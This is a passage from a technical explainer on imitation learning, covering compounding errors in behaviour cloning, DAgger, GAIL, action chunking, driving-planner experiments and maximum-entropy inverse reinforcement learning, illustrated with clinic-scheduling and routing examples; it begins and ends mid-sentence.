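$T$ does not appear in the formula. In the clinic example, a session in which every caller is refused loses 8,750 points, the maximum. If the receptionist follows one fixed rule out of a million that the model could represent, and there are 500 logged sessions, the formula limits the extra points the clone loses to 28% of that maximum, or about 2,450, with 95% confidence. With 5,000 sessions, the limit is about 245 points. These limits are loose, so how they scale is more useful than their exact values. If the 500 sessions were twice as long, the limit would still be 28% of the maximum.

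The result depends on several assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

The total cost must have a fixed range, $R$. If a plan ends in a single success or failure, $R$ is 1 and the extra cost doesn't depend on the plan's length. If every step can cost up to 1, then $R=T$ and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$, which is still much better than $T^2$. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can improve on that rate in general, even one that questions the expert during training.

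Avoiding quadratic error growth requires using the same model at every step of the plan, so that every call in the log helps to train it. If the analyst fits a separate model for each position in the session, each model learns from only one call per session, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the quadratic growth returns.

If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of sessions. Halving the gap then takes four times as many sessions, instead of the twice as many needed with a deterministic expert. The slowdown depends on whether the random choices affect the outcome. If a manager swaps Ana and Ben at random and either rota works equally well, the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term vanishes. If the choices differ in quality, a clone that gets their frequencies slightly wrong performs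 worse than the manager.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, meaning that it is one of the $|\Pi|$ candidates. Foster and colleagues also give guarantees for the misspecified case, where this assumption fails, but leave a thorough study to others.

They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari video game, using policies trained by reinforcement learning as the experts. With rewards scaled to remove the effect of length, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the horizon, and in the Atari game it fell slightly. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. The test conditions favoured the theory, because its assumption that the clone can represent the expert is much easier to meet when the expert is a trained model than when it is a nurse or a dispatcher.

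### What more data cannot fix

A clone makes *sampling errors* because its log is finite, and they become rarer as the log grows. Misspecification causes errors that remain however large the log is. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues works because sampling errors can be kept rare per run, but misspecification can keep the error rate per step above some minimum. If the clone cannot predict the expert's action in 1% of steps, no number of sessions gets $e$ much below 0.01, and if the mistakes are permanent, the figures in the table apply again.

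Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, looked for this effect in three simulated tasks: a running two-legged walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. The experts saw the simulation's exact state, while the learners saw only the last three camera images, which did not fully reveal it. They varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and ran each setting five times. They scaled rewards so that a whole run was worth at most 1, then divided the shortfall in reward relative to the expert by the clone's average error in predicting actions. If errors merely added up, this scaled shortfall would stay flat as the horizon grew. The clone's rose strongly. DAgger's rose less, probably because it had learned to recover from mistakes.

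Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. Based on both results, Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of the growth than sampling error.

The suggestion fits the theory well, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing two papers that differ in more than misspecification. Only one used camera images, which are harder to learn from even when they contain everything the learner needs. Song and colleagues also note that imperfect training could partly explain their learners' errors in predicting the state. A more convincing test would keep the task and the amount of data fixed and change only what the learner can see or represent.

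### Continuous actions can make errors grow exponentially

In the guarantees so far, each decision is either right or wrong. This suits choosing a physician but not choosing a steering angle. A clone that should turn the wheel by 10 degrees and turns it by 10.001 has made a mistake by this standard, and it will make one at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this is unavoidable. Even for simple curves and perfect data, a learner can get its average distance from the expert down to about $1/n$ while its rate of exact agreement remains zero. The probability that a run contains a disagreement is then 100%, so the bounds above are not useful.

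The effect of small copying errors over a long plan depends on whether the deviations they cause shrink or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that cloning can fail badly even in *exponentially stable* systems, where the effect of any nudge fades by at least a fixed proportion per step, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. In the problems they constructed, a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to some small $\varepsilon$, yet over $T$ steps its performance falls short of the expert's by at least order $1.05^T\varepsilon$, until the shortfall reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

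One example is a machine with two readings, $x$ and $y$, which should both be zero. In the recorded runs $x$ is always zero, so the log contains the expert's response to $y$ but not to $x$. The machine could be type A or type B, and the log looks the same for both.

In one version of the construction, $x$ on its own would grow by a factor of 1.2 per step in machine A, but its interaction with $y$ holds it back. The expert's response to $y$ happens to cancel that interaction. This does no harm when the expert is in control, because the expert also corrects $x$ directly. A clone that copies only the recorded response to $y$ removes the machine's natural brake and has to guess the correction for $x$. If it responds to $x$ with an action of $a$ times $x$, then at each step $x$ is multiplied by

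$$1.2+a \;\text{ in machine A}, \qquad a-0.95 \;\text{ in machine B}.$$

The right response in machine A is $a=-1.2$, which removes the deviation in one step. In machine B, the same response multiplies the deviation by $-2.15$, so it more than doubles and changes sign at each step. The best compromise is $a=-0.125$, which makes the deviation grow by 7.5% per step in both machines, so one millimetre becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps. The full construction adds a first step that no learner can copy perfectly from a finite log, so there is always a small initial deviation.

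Doing nothing would have been safe, because both machines settle down by themselves. In a simulation of the hard case, sending random commands did better than every learned policy. Open-loop and closed-loop tests also disagreed sharply in this simulation. As training went on, the clone's error on held-out expert data kept falling, but it performed worse in use.

The theorem covers any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning that doesn't interact further with the system. It assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics, since otherwise it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. The learner's policy must also be smooth, have no memory, and add either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere, as is true of most simple neural network controllers. Finally, the expert's data must be narrow, because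 ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth if the recorded states are spread out enough in every direction. For systems that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a stronger result, that errors can double at every step no matter what policy the learner uses.

These are worst cases. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, a walking robot also had continuous actions, but its clone's shortfall did not grow with the horizon. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for simple clones of physical systems, but it doesn't imply that a typical clone will fail.

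### The dispute over action chunking

Most modern robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before observing again. This usually improves performance, even though the robot can't react to anything in the meantime. Researchers disagree about why it helps.

Stability offers one explanation for why action chunking helps. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is stable when nobody is steering. In the two-machine example, errors grow because the clone keeps responding to its own deviations. It doesn't respond during a chunk, so the system's natural stability has time to reduce the deviation. Many robots meet the stability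 condition because a fast low-level controller already moves the arm to the position the policy specifies. The theorem assumes a deterministic expert that reacts only to the current state, which the learner sees in full, so chunking can help even when the expert is easy to describe.

For systems that aren't stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data includes small deviations and the expert's corrections. In a simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly go back to the expert.

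Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that memory is usually more important. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done. They may pause for a moment or stick to a plan they chose earlier. Most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, so they can't tell, for example, how long a pause has lasted. Carrying out a whole chunk of actions lets the policy reproduce such behaviour without remembering anything.

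To test this, they trained policies on four simulated tasks, including furniture assembly and inserting a gear. Each policy took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied the number of actions carried out before the next observation from 1 to 15. Then they changed only the expert. When the demonstrations came from an automated expert that reacted only to the current state, success generally fell as the robot carried out more actions between observations, and observing after every action worked best. On the furniture task, they also tried to reduce compounding errors directly with a variant of DAgger, but this had much less effect on the best number of actions than changing the expert did. When they gave policies a long enough memory, carrying out several actions between observations no longer helped.

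These results conflict with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which chunking still helped a robot hang up a tool even though the expert reacted only to the current state. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The training set was fairly small, which would exaggerate compounding errors. The expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only the successful runs may have made the remaining behaviour depend on more than the current state. Both explanations are plausible but not conclusive.

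Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that chunks may not be necessary. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* compares chunking with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Across 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed policies succeeded at least as often as the chunking ones. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the camera image from ten steps earlier, which suggests that people act with a lag rather than reacting only to the current state.

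Lazzati and colleagues agree with Zeng and colleagues that human memory and delay matter, but they find that chunking also reduces compounding errors. Relying on older observations is often enough to get this benefit. In some other tasks, a fixed delay didn't explain the whole benefit, and they found that a chunking policy there behaves like a group of policies with different delays, whose errors partly cancel. Choosing the delay at random at each step matched chunking in every setting they tried, including on real robots, and deliberately training a group of delayed policies often did better.

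The groups disagree partly because they ask different questions. Zhang and colleagues show that chunking *can* prevent errors from growing exponentially when nothing else is wrong with the data. Experiments in the two 2026 papers measure what makes the difference in common manipulation tasks, and in both papers the demonstrators' dependence on the past plays a large part. How much compounding errors add to this probably varies with the task and the amount of data.

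### Which results apply to schedules and routes

A planner picks the next stop, the next job or a physician from a list, so a clone can match the expert exactly. The quadratic bound, recoverability and the guarantee for log loss all apply to such problems. The extra cost never exceeds $T^2e$, so it can't grow exponentially. However, only the mathematics carries over to these problems. The experiments used simulated bodies, video games, text and robot arms, and real rosters may violate the assumptions in ways specific to rostering.

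Copying errors build up until the problem resets, so the relevant horizon is the number of decisions made before then. A clinic session starts with empty diaries, so the previous day's mistakes don't carry over, but a warehouse keeps its stock from one day to the next, which gives errors much longer to accumulate.

If the expert is a solver, an analyst can measure how well a plan recovers from a mistake. The analyst forces a wrong decision in a simulator, lets the solver finish the plan, and compares the cost with that of an undisturbed run. Repeating this at different points shows which decisions are dangerous. The worst are likely to be where constraints are tight, because one bad choice there can make it impossible to finish the plan without violating a constraint. It may be worth having the solver make these decisions or a human check them, even if the clone handles the rest.

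The misspecification argument also applies, perhaps more strongly than in the walking tasks, because booking logs leave out much of what the receptionist hears.

Order sizes and generator outputs are quantities, much like a steering angle. Ordering 101 crates instead of 100 hardly matters by itself, but the error can shrink or grow depending on how the clone responds to the extra stock. If the clone orders up to a target level, ordering ten crates too many today leads it to order ten fewer tomorrow, and the error disappears. If it has learned to order more when stock is high, because stock and orders were both high during busy seasons in the log, then each excess leads to a larger one. An analyst can check for this by adding a few crates to the starting stock in a simulator and watching whether the difference shrinks.

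Action chunking is mostly a technique for physical control. A receptionist can't commit to the next five bookings before knowing who will call, and a late van doesn't return to schedule by itself the way a stable robot arm returns to its path. The explanation based on memory is more relevant to operational planning. A dispatcher partway through a plan makes choices that look arbitrary from the current map, which is all the clone is given. The chess network that switched between different ways of winning had a similar problem. Giving the clone the dispatcher's current plan, or having it predict several stops together, could help.

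## What is gained by letting the learner act while it trains?

Cloning doesn't correct the learner's errors in states that only the learner reaches. Running the learner during training makes it possible to correct them. In DAgger, the expert provides the corrections, while occupancy matching uses trial and error in a simulator and needs no new labels. The choice between them depends largely on whether it is easier to get more of the expert's time or a simulator that resembles the real job.

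### How DAgger works

The algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced is a short loop around ordinary supervised learning.

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form the mixed policy $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the expert decides with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner decides otherwise.
3. Run $\pi_i$ for one or more whole sessions and record every state it reaches.
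4. Ask the expert for the right decision in each of those states.
5. Add the states and answers to $D$, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $D$.
7. After $N$ rounds, return the policy that did best in validation.

Nobody carries out the receptionist's answers from step 4. If the learner books a routine patient whom she would have refused, the booking stays in the diary, and she then has to say what she would do about the next caller with that booking in place, which provides the kind of example that the log lacks.

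Usually $\beta_1=1$, which makes the first round plain cloning. In the simplest version, the learner has full control in every later round. Another option is to phase the expert out gradually, because early policies make so many mistakes that they reach states no later policy will see.

### Why the guarantee holds

Because DAgger's training data depend on the learner, Ross and colleagues based their proof on the theory of *online learning*, in which a learner commits to a policy each round and only then finds out the loss for that round. For DAgger, the loss in round $i$ is

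$$L_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

the disagreement between $\pi$ and the expert on states that the policy from round $i$ reached. The *average regret* compares the learner's losses with those of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight:

$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_i(\hat\pi_i)\;-\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}.$$

A method has *no regret* if $\gamma_N$ tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all the data so far has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with no flat stretches.

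The useful step is that $L_i(\hat\pi_i)$ measures a policy on its own states. These losses average $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. Putting that policy's error into the performance difference lemma from the previous section gives

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+\mu T(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N),$$

leaving out a small term for rounds in which the expert shares control. Since $\gamma_N$ shrinks at roughly the rate $1/N$, a number of rounds proportional to $\mu T$, up to logarithmic factors, reduces its contribution to a constant.

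The extra cost then grows only linearly with $T$ if two quantities stay small. One is the recoverability parameter $\mu$, which equals $T$ for the van on the wrong ferry and makes the bound quadratic again. The other is $\varepsilon_N$, which is small only if a single policy agrees with the expert across the states from all the rounds. A misspecified policy class may not contain such a policy. The proof also doesn't strictly cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. The guarantee applies to the best of the $N$ policies, which may not be the last one.

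### What DAgger fixed in practice

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on a racing game, with a person steering a kart around a track that floats in space. A policy trained by behavioural cloning kept falling off. Recording more laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. DAgger added about 1,000 labelled states per round, and its policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

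In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone therefore never learned what to do when pressed up against one and often stayed stuck there. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the planner then labelled those states. After 20 rounds of 5,000 labels, the learner travelled about 3,000 of roughly 4,250 units per stage. Phasing the planner out gradually made little difference (3,030 against 2,980).

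The gain was much smaller in a test on reading handwritten words, where the program used its prediction of each letter as one of the inputs for predicting the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, so the learner's mistakes caused less distribution shift for DAgger to correct.

### The price in labels

Every state in every run needs a label, so twenty rounds of ten simulated clinic sessions, with 100 calls each, require 20,000 labels. A solver that takes five seconds per label would need about 28 hours, or about an hour and a half on 20 processors. A receptionist who takes ten seconds per label would need about 56 hours. In the worst-case theory, the number of sessions required with a finite number of runs is proportional to $\mu^2T^2$. For 100 calls and $\mu=1$, that means something like a million labels, compared with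 the 15,000 or so needed in the kart experiment.

That money might be better spent on more demonstrations. As mentioned in the previous section, Foster and colleagues proved that even a method that questions the expert can't beat cloning in general when expert data is counted in whole sessions. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single states instead and reach a different conclusion.

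Suppose that a label on a state the learner reached costs $C$ times as much as one recorded decision, with $C$ at least 1. Li and Zhang's method runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert about that state alone and updates immediately. They prove that, ignoring constants, $N$ such labels limit the extra cost to

$$\frac{\mu T\log|\Pi|}{N}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \frac{R\,T\log|\Pi|}{CN}$$

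for a clone trained on as many recorded sessions as the same money would buy. So interaction has the better guarantee if $C$ is well below $R/\mu$, the most a whole run can cost divided by the most a single mistake can cost.

At the clinic, $R$ is 8,750 points, and a bad booking might eventually lead to two urgent refusals, a loss of 400 points. $R/\mu$ is therefore about 22, so an interactive label could cost several times as much as a logged one and still be better value. For the ferry, $R$ and $\mu$ both equal $T$, so the ratio is 1 and there is nothing to gain from interaction. These ratios compare upper limits, so they are only a rough guide to actual performance. They also assume a deterministic expert whose policy the learner can represent exactly.

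Asking the expert about only one state per run matters for the proof. A hundred labels from one session all concern the same policy, and the learner can't use any of them until the session ends. In theory, this wastes a factor of $T$ in labels. But asking about one state per run means that each label requires an entire simulated session, and Li and Zhang don't count the simulation.

The method was tested on four simulated robots in 1,000-step runs. When all labels were counted equally, it matched or beat behavior cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, and its advantage was larger on the harder tasks. The theorem doesn't cover these robots because their actions are continuous.

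### Starting from a log

Few organisations would start without demonstrations, and DAgger usually uses some in its first round. Li and Zhang use an artificial problem to show how much starting with demonstrations can matter. An expert walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Occasionally the walker lands by chance on a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area that the expert never visits but would know how to leave.

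A clone learns the cliff edge from the log but gets trapped in the rest area, because the log has no example of leaving it. A purely interactive learner could query the expert about the rest area, but it keeps falling off the cliff before it gets there. The hybrid method first discards every policy that contradicts the log, then queries the expert. The log only has to cover the cliff edge, and a few queries cover the rest area. In a simulation with a 100-step horizon, a hybrid learner that started with 800 recorded decisions did much better than either alternative for the same number of labels.

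On the simulated robots, the hybrid was the best choice when an interactive label cost twice as much as a recorded one, as long as the split between the two kinds of label suited the task. In general, Li and Zhang prove only that the hybrid isn't much worse than the better of its two sources, and the cloning part of the bound may be loose by up to a factor of $T$.

The cliff problem seems to be a good model of planning under tight constraints. A learner that starts untrained will spend most of its early sessions in plans that can no longer be fixed, where labels are almost useless.

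### Matching the expert's occupancy

If the expert is unavailable but a simulator exists, the learner can practise until its sessions look like the expert's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) sets this up as a game between two models. The policy makes decisions, and the *discriminator*, $D(s,a)$, estimates the probability that a state-decision pair came from the learner rather than the expert. Each round of GAIL has three steps.

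1. Run the policy in the simulator.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise $D$ on the learner's pairs and lower it on the expert's.
3. Treat $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost of decision $a$ in state $s$, and improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning.

In symbols, the two models are solving

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi^*}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

Ho and Ermon also allow a bonus for randomness in the policy, which they used on only one of their nine tasks.

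For a given policy, the best possible discriminator is $D=\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi^*})$. Suppose the learner meets a full diary at noon and turns the caller away three times as often as the receptionist does. Then $D$ is 0.75 for that state-action pair, and its cost is $\log 0.75\approx-0.29$. A pair that the learner produces only a third as often as she does has $D=0.25$ and a cost of about $-1.39$. Training minimises the cost, so it pushes the policy to produce overused pairs less often and underused pairs more often. Once the two occupancies are equal, $D$ is one half everywhere and the cost no longer favours any change to the policy.

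Reinforcement learning adds up costs over the rest of the session, so a careless booking at nine o'clock bears the cost of the overfull diary at noon. Cloning treats the two calls as unrelated questions. This also changes how errors grow. If the learner's occupancy differs from the expert's in a fraction $\delta$ of cases, then the formula for total cost in terms of occupancy gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;T\delta.$$

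The bound is proportional to $T$ and doesn't contain $\mu$. Permanent mistakes don't weaken it, but they make a small $\delta$ harder to achieve, because one early mistake spoils every later state.

Learning from consequences can favour a decision that the expert would not make. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes a path with three rows, where the aim is to stay out of the bottom one. The expert always walks along the middle. Suppose the learner tends to slip down a row at the second step. A clone copies the expert's first step, so it sometimes slips into the bottom row and stays there. A learner that practises to the end of the path can discover that moving up a row first makes the slip harmless. However, this works only if the learned cost is the same for the top and middle rows. A discriminator that can penalise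 any difference from the expert would penalise the top row too.

### What the game costs

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with very few demonstrations. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning was more efficient on one task, moving a simple arm to a target.

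That advantage is due in large part to scarce data. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-decision pairs. When Swamy and colleagues gave learners 25 demonstrations on similar tasks, plain cloning already matched the expert, so they had to make the test harder by having the simulator replace some of the learner's actions with random ones.

GAIL also needed about as much simulation as training the expert from scratch on the true objective. This makes it a poor choice for an organisation that has both a simulator and a stated objective, because ordinary reinforcement learning would take similar effort and wouldn't aim to match the expert's performance. GAIL makes more sense where nobody can write down the objective. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to save time. They also note that DAgger can get the right decision from the expert, whereas GAIL has to find it by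 random exploration.

Training can also be unstable, because the cost function changes every time the discriminator does and the policy is learning from noisy estimates. Ho and Ermon limit how far the policy may change in one round. To get a strong version for comparison, Swamy and colleagues changed the measure of difference between learner and expert, penalised discriminators whose output changes too abruptly, and replaced the optimisers for both models.

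Training against a discriminator would probably be harder with schedules. Ho and Ermon point out that a learner matching a finite log exactly could never enter a situation missing from that log. Almost every clinic diary is unique, so a flexible discriminator could memorise the logged diaries and label all others as the learner's. Every decision would then look equally bad, and the policy would get no signal about how to improve.

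### Starting from the expert's states

Reinforcement learning uses much of the simulation for exploration, because it has to discover which early decisions make a good finish possible. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case this takes a number of interactions proportional to $|A|^T$, where $|A|$ is the number of options at each step and $T$ is the number of decisions. With five options, $|A|^T$ is nearly 10 million for ten decisions and about 95 trillion for twenty.

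The demonstrations already show which states lie on the way to a good finish, so practice runs can start from those states. One version works backwards. It loads recorded states from the last step and learns the final decision. It then loads states from the step before and learns that decision given the one already learned, and repeats this until it reaches the start. Each stage is a small problem, and the worst-case number of interactions becomes polynomial in $T$. Another version trains a single policy from recorded states at random points in the session.

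A learner that always starts in the expert's states gets too little practice at recovering from its own early mistakes, and Swamy and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth of errors can return. They therefore start each run from a recorded state with probability $\alpha$, starting normally otherwise. This mixture beat their strengthened version of GAIL on four of five tasks. An $\alpha$ of one half worked best for walking and running, where the learner has to get up to speed before it can match the expert. Starting every run from a recorded state worked best for mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty.

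Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) reduce exploration in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by mixing the expert's data into the data for the reinforcement learning step. The learner then only has to do as well as the expert under each new cost function, rather than find the best policy for it. They report that this needs far less interaction than the standard approach on a set of continuous control tasks.

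*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that restarting from chosen states is often impractical for a physical robot. A scheduling simulator, however, can restart from any recorded diary or stock level if the log describes it completely.

### Evidence from driving

Some of the largest tests of these ideas come from self-driving cars. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) describes three policies trained on 10 million ten-second recordings from Waymo's cars in San Francisco: one by cloning, one with a variant of GAIL and one with both. The simulator was differentiable, meaning the researchers could calculate directly how a small change in one action alters the car's later positions. This makes training less noisy than in standard GAIL.

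The table shows closed-loop results on 18,593 recordings where the car could have taken more than one route. Success means following the chosen route without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training | Success, recorded route | Collisions, recorded route | Success, new route | Collisions, new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 92.2% | 4.9% | 80.3% | 11.1% |
| GAIL variant | 95.9% | 1.3% | 88.1% | 4.8% |
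| Both | 97.1% | 0.7% | 89.7% | 4.4% |

Practice in the simulator removed most of the cloned policy's collisions on recorded routes and more than half on new ones. Keeping some cloning in the training helped, though on new routes its effect on collisions was within the margin of error.

On a broader sample of 82,198 recordings, the combined policy succeeded 98.2% of the time and the replayed expert 98.6%, but their collision rates were 0.77% and 0.05%. Part of the collision gap comes from the test, because the other cars repeated their recorded movements and did not react when the policy drove differently from the expert.

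Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Mistakes*, corrected a clone without an expert or a discriminator. They ran it in a simulator, collected the scenarios where it failed, and used simple rules to check each candidate manoeuvre. They then trained it to give the manoeuvres that passed a higher probability, alongside ordinary cloning on the expert's data.

On nuPlan, a public benchmark for driving planners, the clone had a closed-loop score of 0.373. A planner that drives straight ahead at constant speed scored 0.294, but it avoided at-fault collisions in 73% of scenarios, compared with 61% for the clone. Correction raised the clone's score to 0.666, still below the 0.703 of a standard rule-based planner. Arasteh and colleagues observed that improvements in open-loop scores did not reflect closed-loop performance, and they stopped using open-loop scores to judge their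 planners.

Results on a second dataset, recorded by drone at four intersections, suggest that most of the gain came from applying the rules to the clone's own failures. Doing so raised success from 58.5% to 87%, compared with 61.3% when the rules were applied only to recorded states. When the rules banned only collisions, the car learned to stop somewhere safe and stay there, and success reached just 65.3%. Arasteh and colleagues had to add a rule against getting stuck. The method therefore combines imitation with a stated objective and carries the usual risk that the objective leaves something out.

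These planners are from 2022 and 2024, so their absolute scores are out of date. The comparisons within each experiment remain more useful, because they keep the model and data the same and change mainly the training.

### When the simulator is wrong

A learner that practises in a simulator learns how the simulator behaves, and an error in the simulator affects DAgger and occupancy matching differently. Suppose a clinic simulator makes every appointment five minutes too short, so diaries fill up more slowly than in a real clinic.

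With DAgger, the receptionist still gives the right answer for each diary she sees. The main problem is that she sees too few nearly full diaries, so the policy will be unprepared for them. If the expert is instead a solver that assumes the same short appointments, its answers are also wrong.

With occupancy matching, the simulator's error can affect the policy's decisions. The logged diaries are fuller than the learner's simulated ones, and training can close that gap by making the learner accept more routine patients. The policy would then have learned to compensate for a fault that exists only in the simulator. Its simulated sessions would look more like the expert's, but in the real clinic the extra bookings would take up time that urgent callers need.

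Bronstein and colleagues measured how much non-reactive traffic can distort a test. In 4,406 busy scenes on new routes, the clone collided in 32.3% of cases when the surrounding cars repeated their recorded movements, and in 17.2% when simulated drivers could react to it. The combined policy's collision rate fell from 14.1% to 7.3%. Both rates roughly halved, but the combined policy still collided less often than the clone. Arasteh and colleagues used non-reactive traffic for both training and testing. They report that some collisions happened when their own car was stuck in a safe spot and tried too late to avoid a fast vehicle that did not react to it.

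Replaying a list of recorded callers has the same weakness. A patient the learner refuses may ring again an hour later, perhaps describing the problem as more urgent, but the list contains only the calls that followed the receptionist's own decisions. DAgger can avoid this by running in the real clinic, with the receptionist taking over some of the calls, but then the learner's mistakes affect real patients.

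## How can a planner's objective be inferred from its plans?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns an objective and plans with it, whereas GAIL uses its learned cost only as a training signal. In the first section, the penalties for refusing patients determined when the receptionist should save her last opening for an urgent caller. An analyst can also infer the penalties from her decisions. If the log shows that she starts refusing routine callers once the chance of a later urgent call passes one quarter, she treats one urgent refusal as roughly as bad as four routine ones, even if she has never said so. The analyst can infer only this ratio, because penalties of 4 and 1 would lead to the same decisions as the clinic's 200 and 50.

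Much of the research on IRL for planning uses road networks because the map is known, the logs are huge, and nobody can write down everything that drivers care about.

### A probability for every route

On a road network, the state is the driver's current road segment, a decision is a turn, and the plan ends at the destination. Let $f(\sigma)$ be a list of feature totals for a route $\sigma$, such as minutes, U-turns and kilometres of unpaved road. The simplest objective is a weighted sum, $\theta\cdot f(\sigma)$, and IRL infers the weights $\theta$.

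It would be natural to look for weights that make every recorded route the best one available. But two drivers making the same trip often take different routes, and apart from ties no set of weights makes both of them best. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed *maximum-entropy IRL*, which gives every route a probability instead. It starts by requiring the model's routes to have the same average features as the recorded ones, $\bar f_E$:

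$$\sum_\sigma p(\sigma)\,f(\sigma)=\bar f_E.$$

Usually many distributions meet this requirement. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\sigma p(\sigma)\log p(\sigma)$, which spreads the probability as evenly as the requirement allows and so adds no assumptions of its own. To find it, attach multipliers $\theta$ to the feature requirement and $\lambda$ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each $p(\sigma)$ to zero:

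$$-\log p(\sigma)-1+\theta\cdot f(\sigma)+\lambda=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(\sigma)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\sigma)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\sigma'}e^{\theta\cdot f(\sigma')}.$$

So a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and the multipliers are the weights in that reward. Slightly worse routes are a little less likely than good ones, and terrible routes are rare.

Fitting the model means choosing the $\theta$ that makes the recorded routes most probable. Their average log-probability is $\theta\cdot\bar f_E-\log Z$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own average of the features, so the gradient is

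$$\nabla_\theta=\bar f_E-\mathbb{E}_\theta[f],$$

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the model's drivers spend more time on the road than the real ones do, the next step of training makes minutes more costly. The function being maximised has no false peaks, so small steps uphill lead to the best weights.

Suppose that drivers can cross a river by a bridge route that takes 10 minutes or by another route that takes 12, and that 73% of them take the bridge. Let the reward be $-w$ times the number of minutes. With $w=0$ the model splits the drivers evenly, which gives an average of 11 minutes. The real average is $0.73\times10+0.27\times12=10.54$ minutes, so training raises $w$. The two averages agree when

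$$\frac{0.73}{0.27}=e^{2w},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\tfrac12\log\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx0.5\text{ per minute}.$$

Then roadworks lengthen the bridge route to 16 minutes. The model predicts that the share of drivers on the bridge will fall to

$$\frac{e^{-0.5\times16}}{e^{-0.5\times16}+e^{-0.5\times12}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{2}}\approx12\%.$$

A clone that learned only the old frequencies still predicts 73%. A clone that received current travel times as an input might adapt, but only if those times varied in its log. IRL makes up for the missing variation by assuming that drivers chose the bridge because it was quicker. If they chose it for the view, IRL's forecast of 12% is wrong. In general, several rewards can explain the same routes.

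### Adding up routes without listing them

The formula for $Z$ sums over every possible route, and there are far too many to add up one by one. A street grid of 20 by 20 blocks has about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners, not counting detours.

The sum has a structure that makes it manageable. Every route from segment $s$ starts with one turn $a$, which leads to some next segment $s'$, and continues with a route from there. If $Z(s)$ is the sum over all routes from $s$ to the destination and $r(s,a)$ is the reward of a single turn and the road after it, then

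$$Z(s)=\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}\,Z(s').$$

At the destination, $Z=1$. Writing $V(s)=\log Z(s)$ gives the *soft Bellman equation*,

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\,r(s,a)+V(s')}.$$

The ordinary Bellman equation, which a shortest-path program solves, has a maximum over the turns where this one has the logarithm of a sum. The sum lets second-best turns contribute a little. The probability of each turn is then

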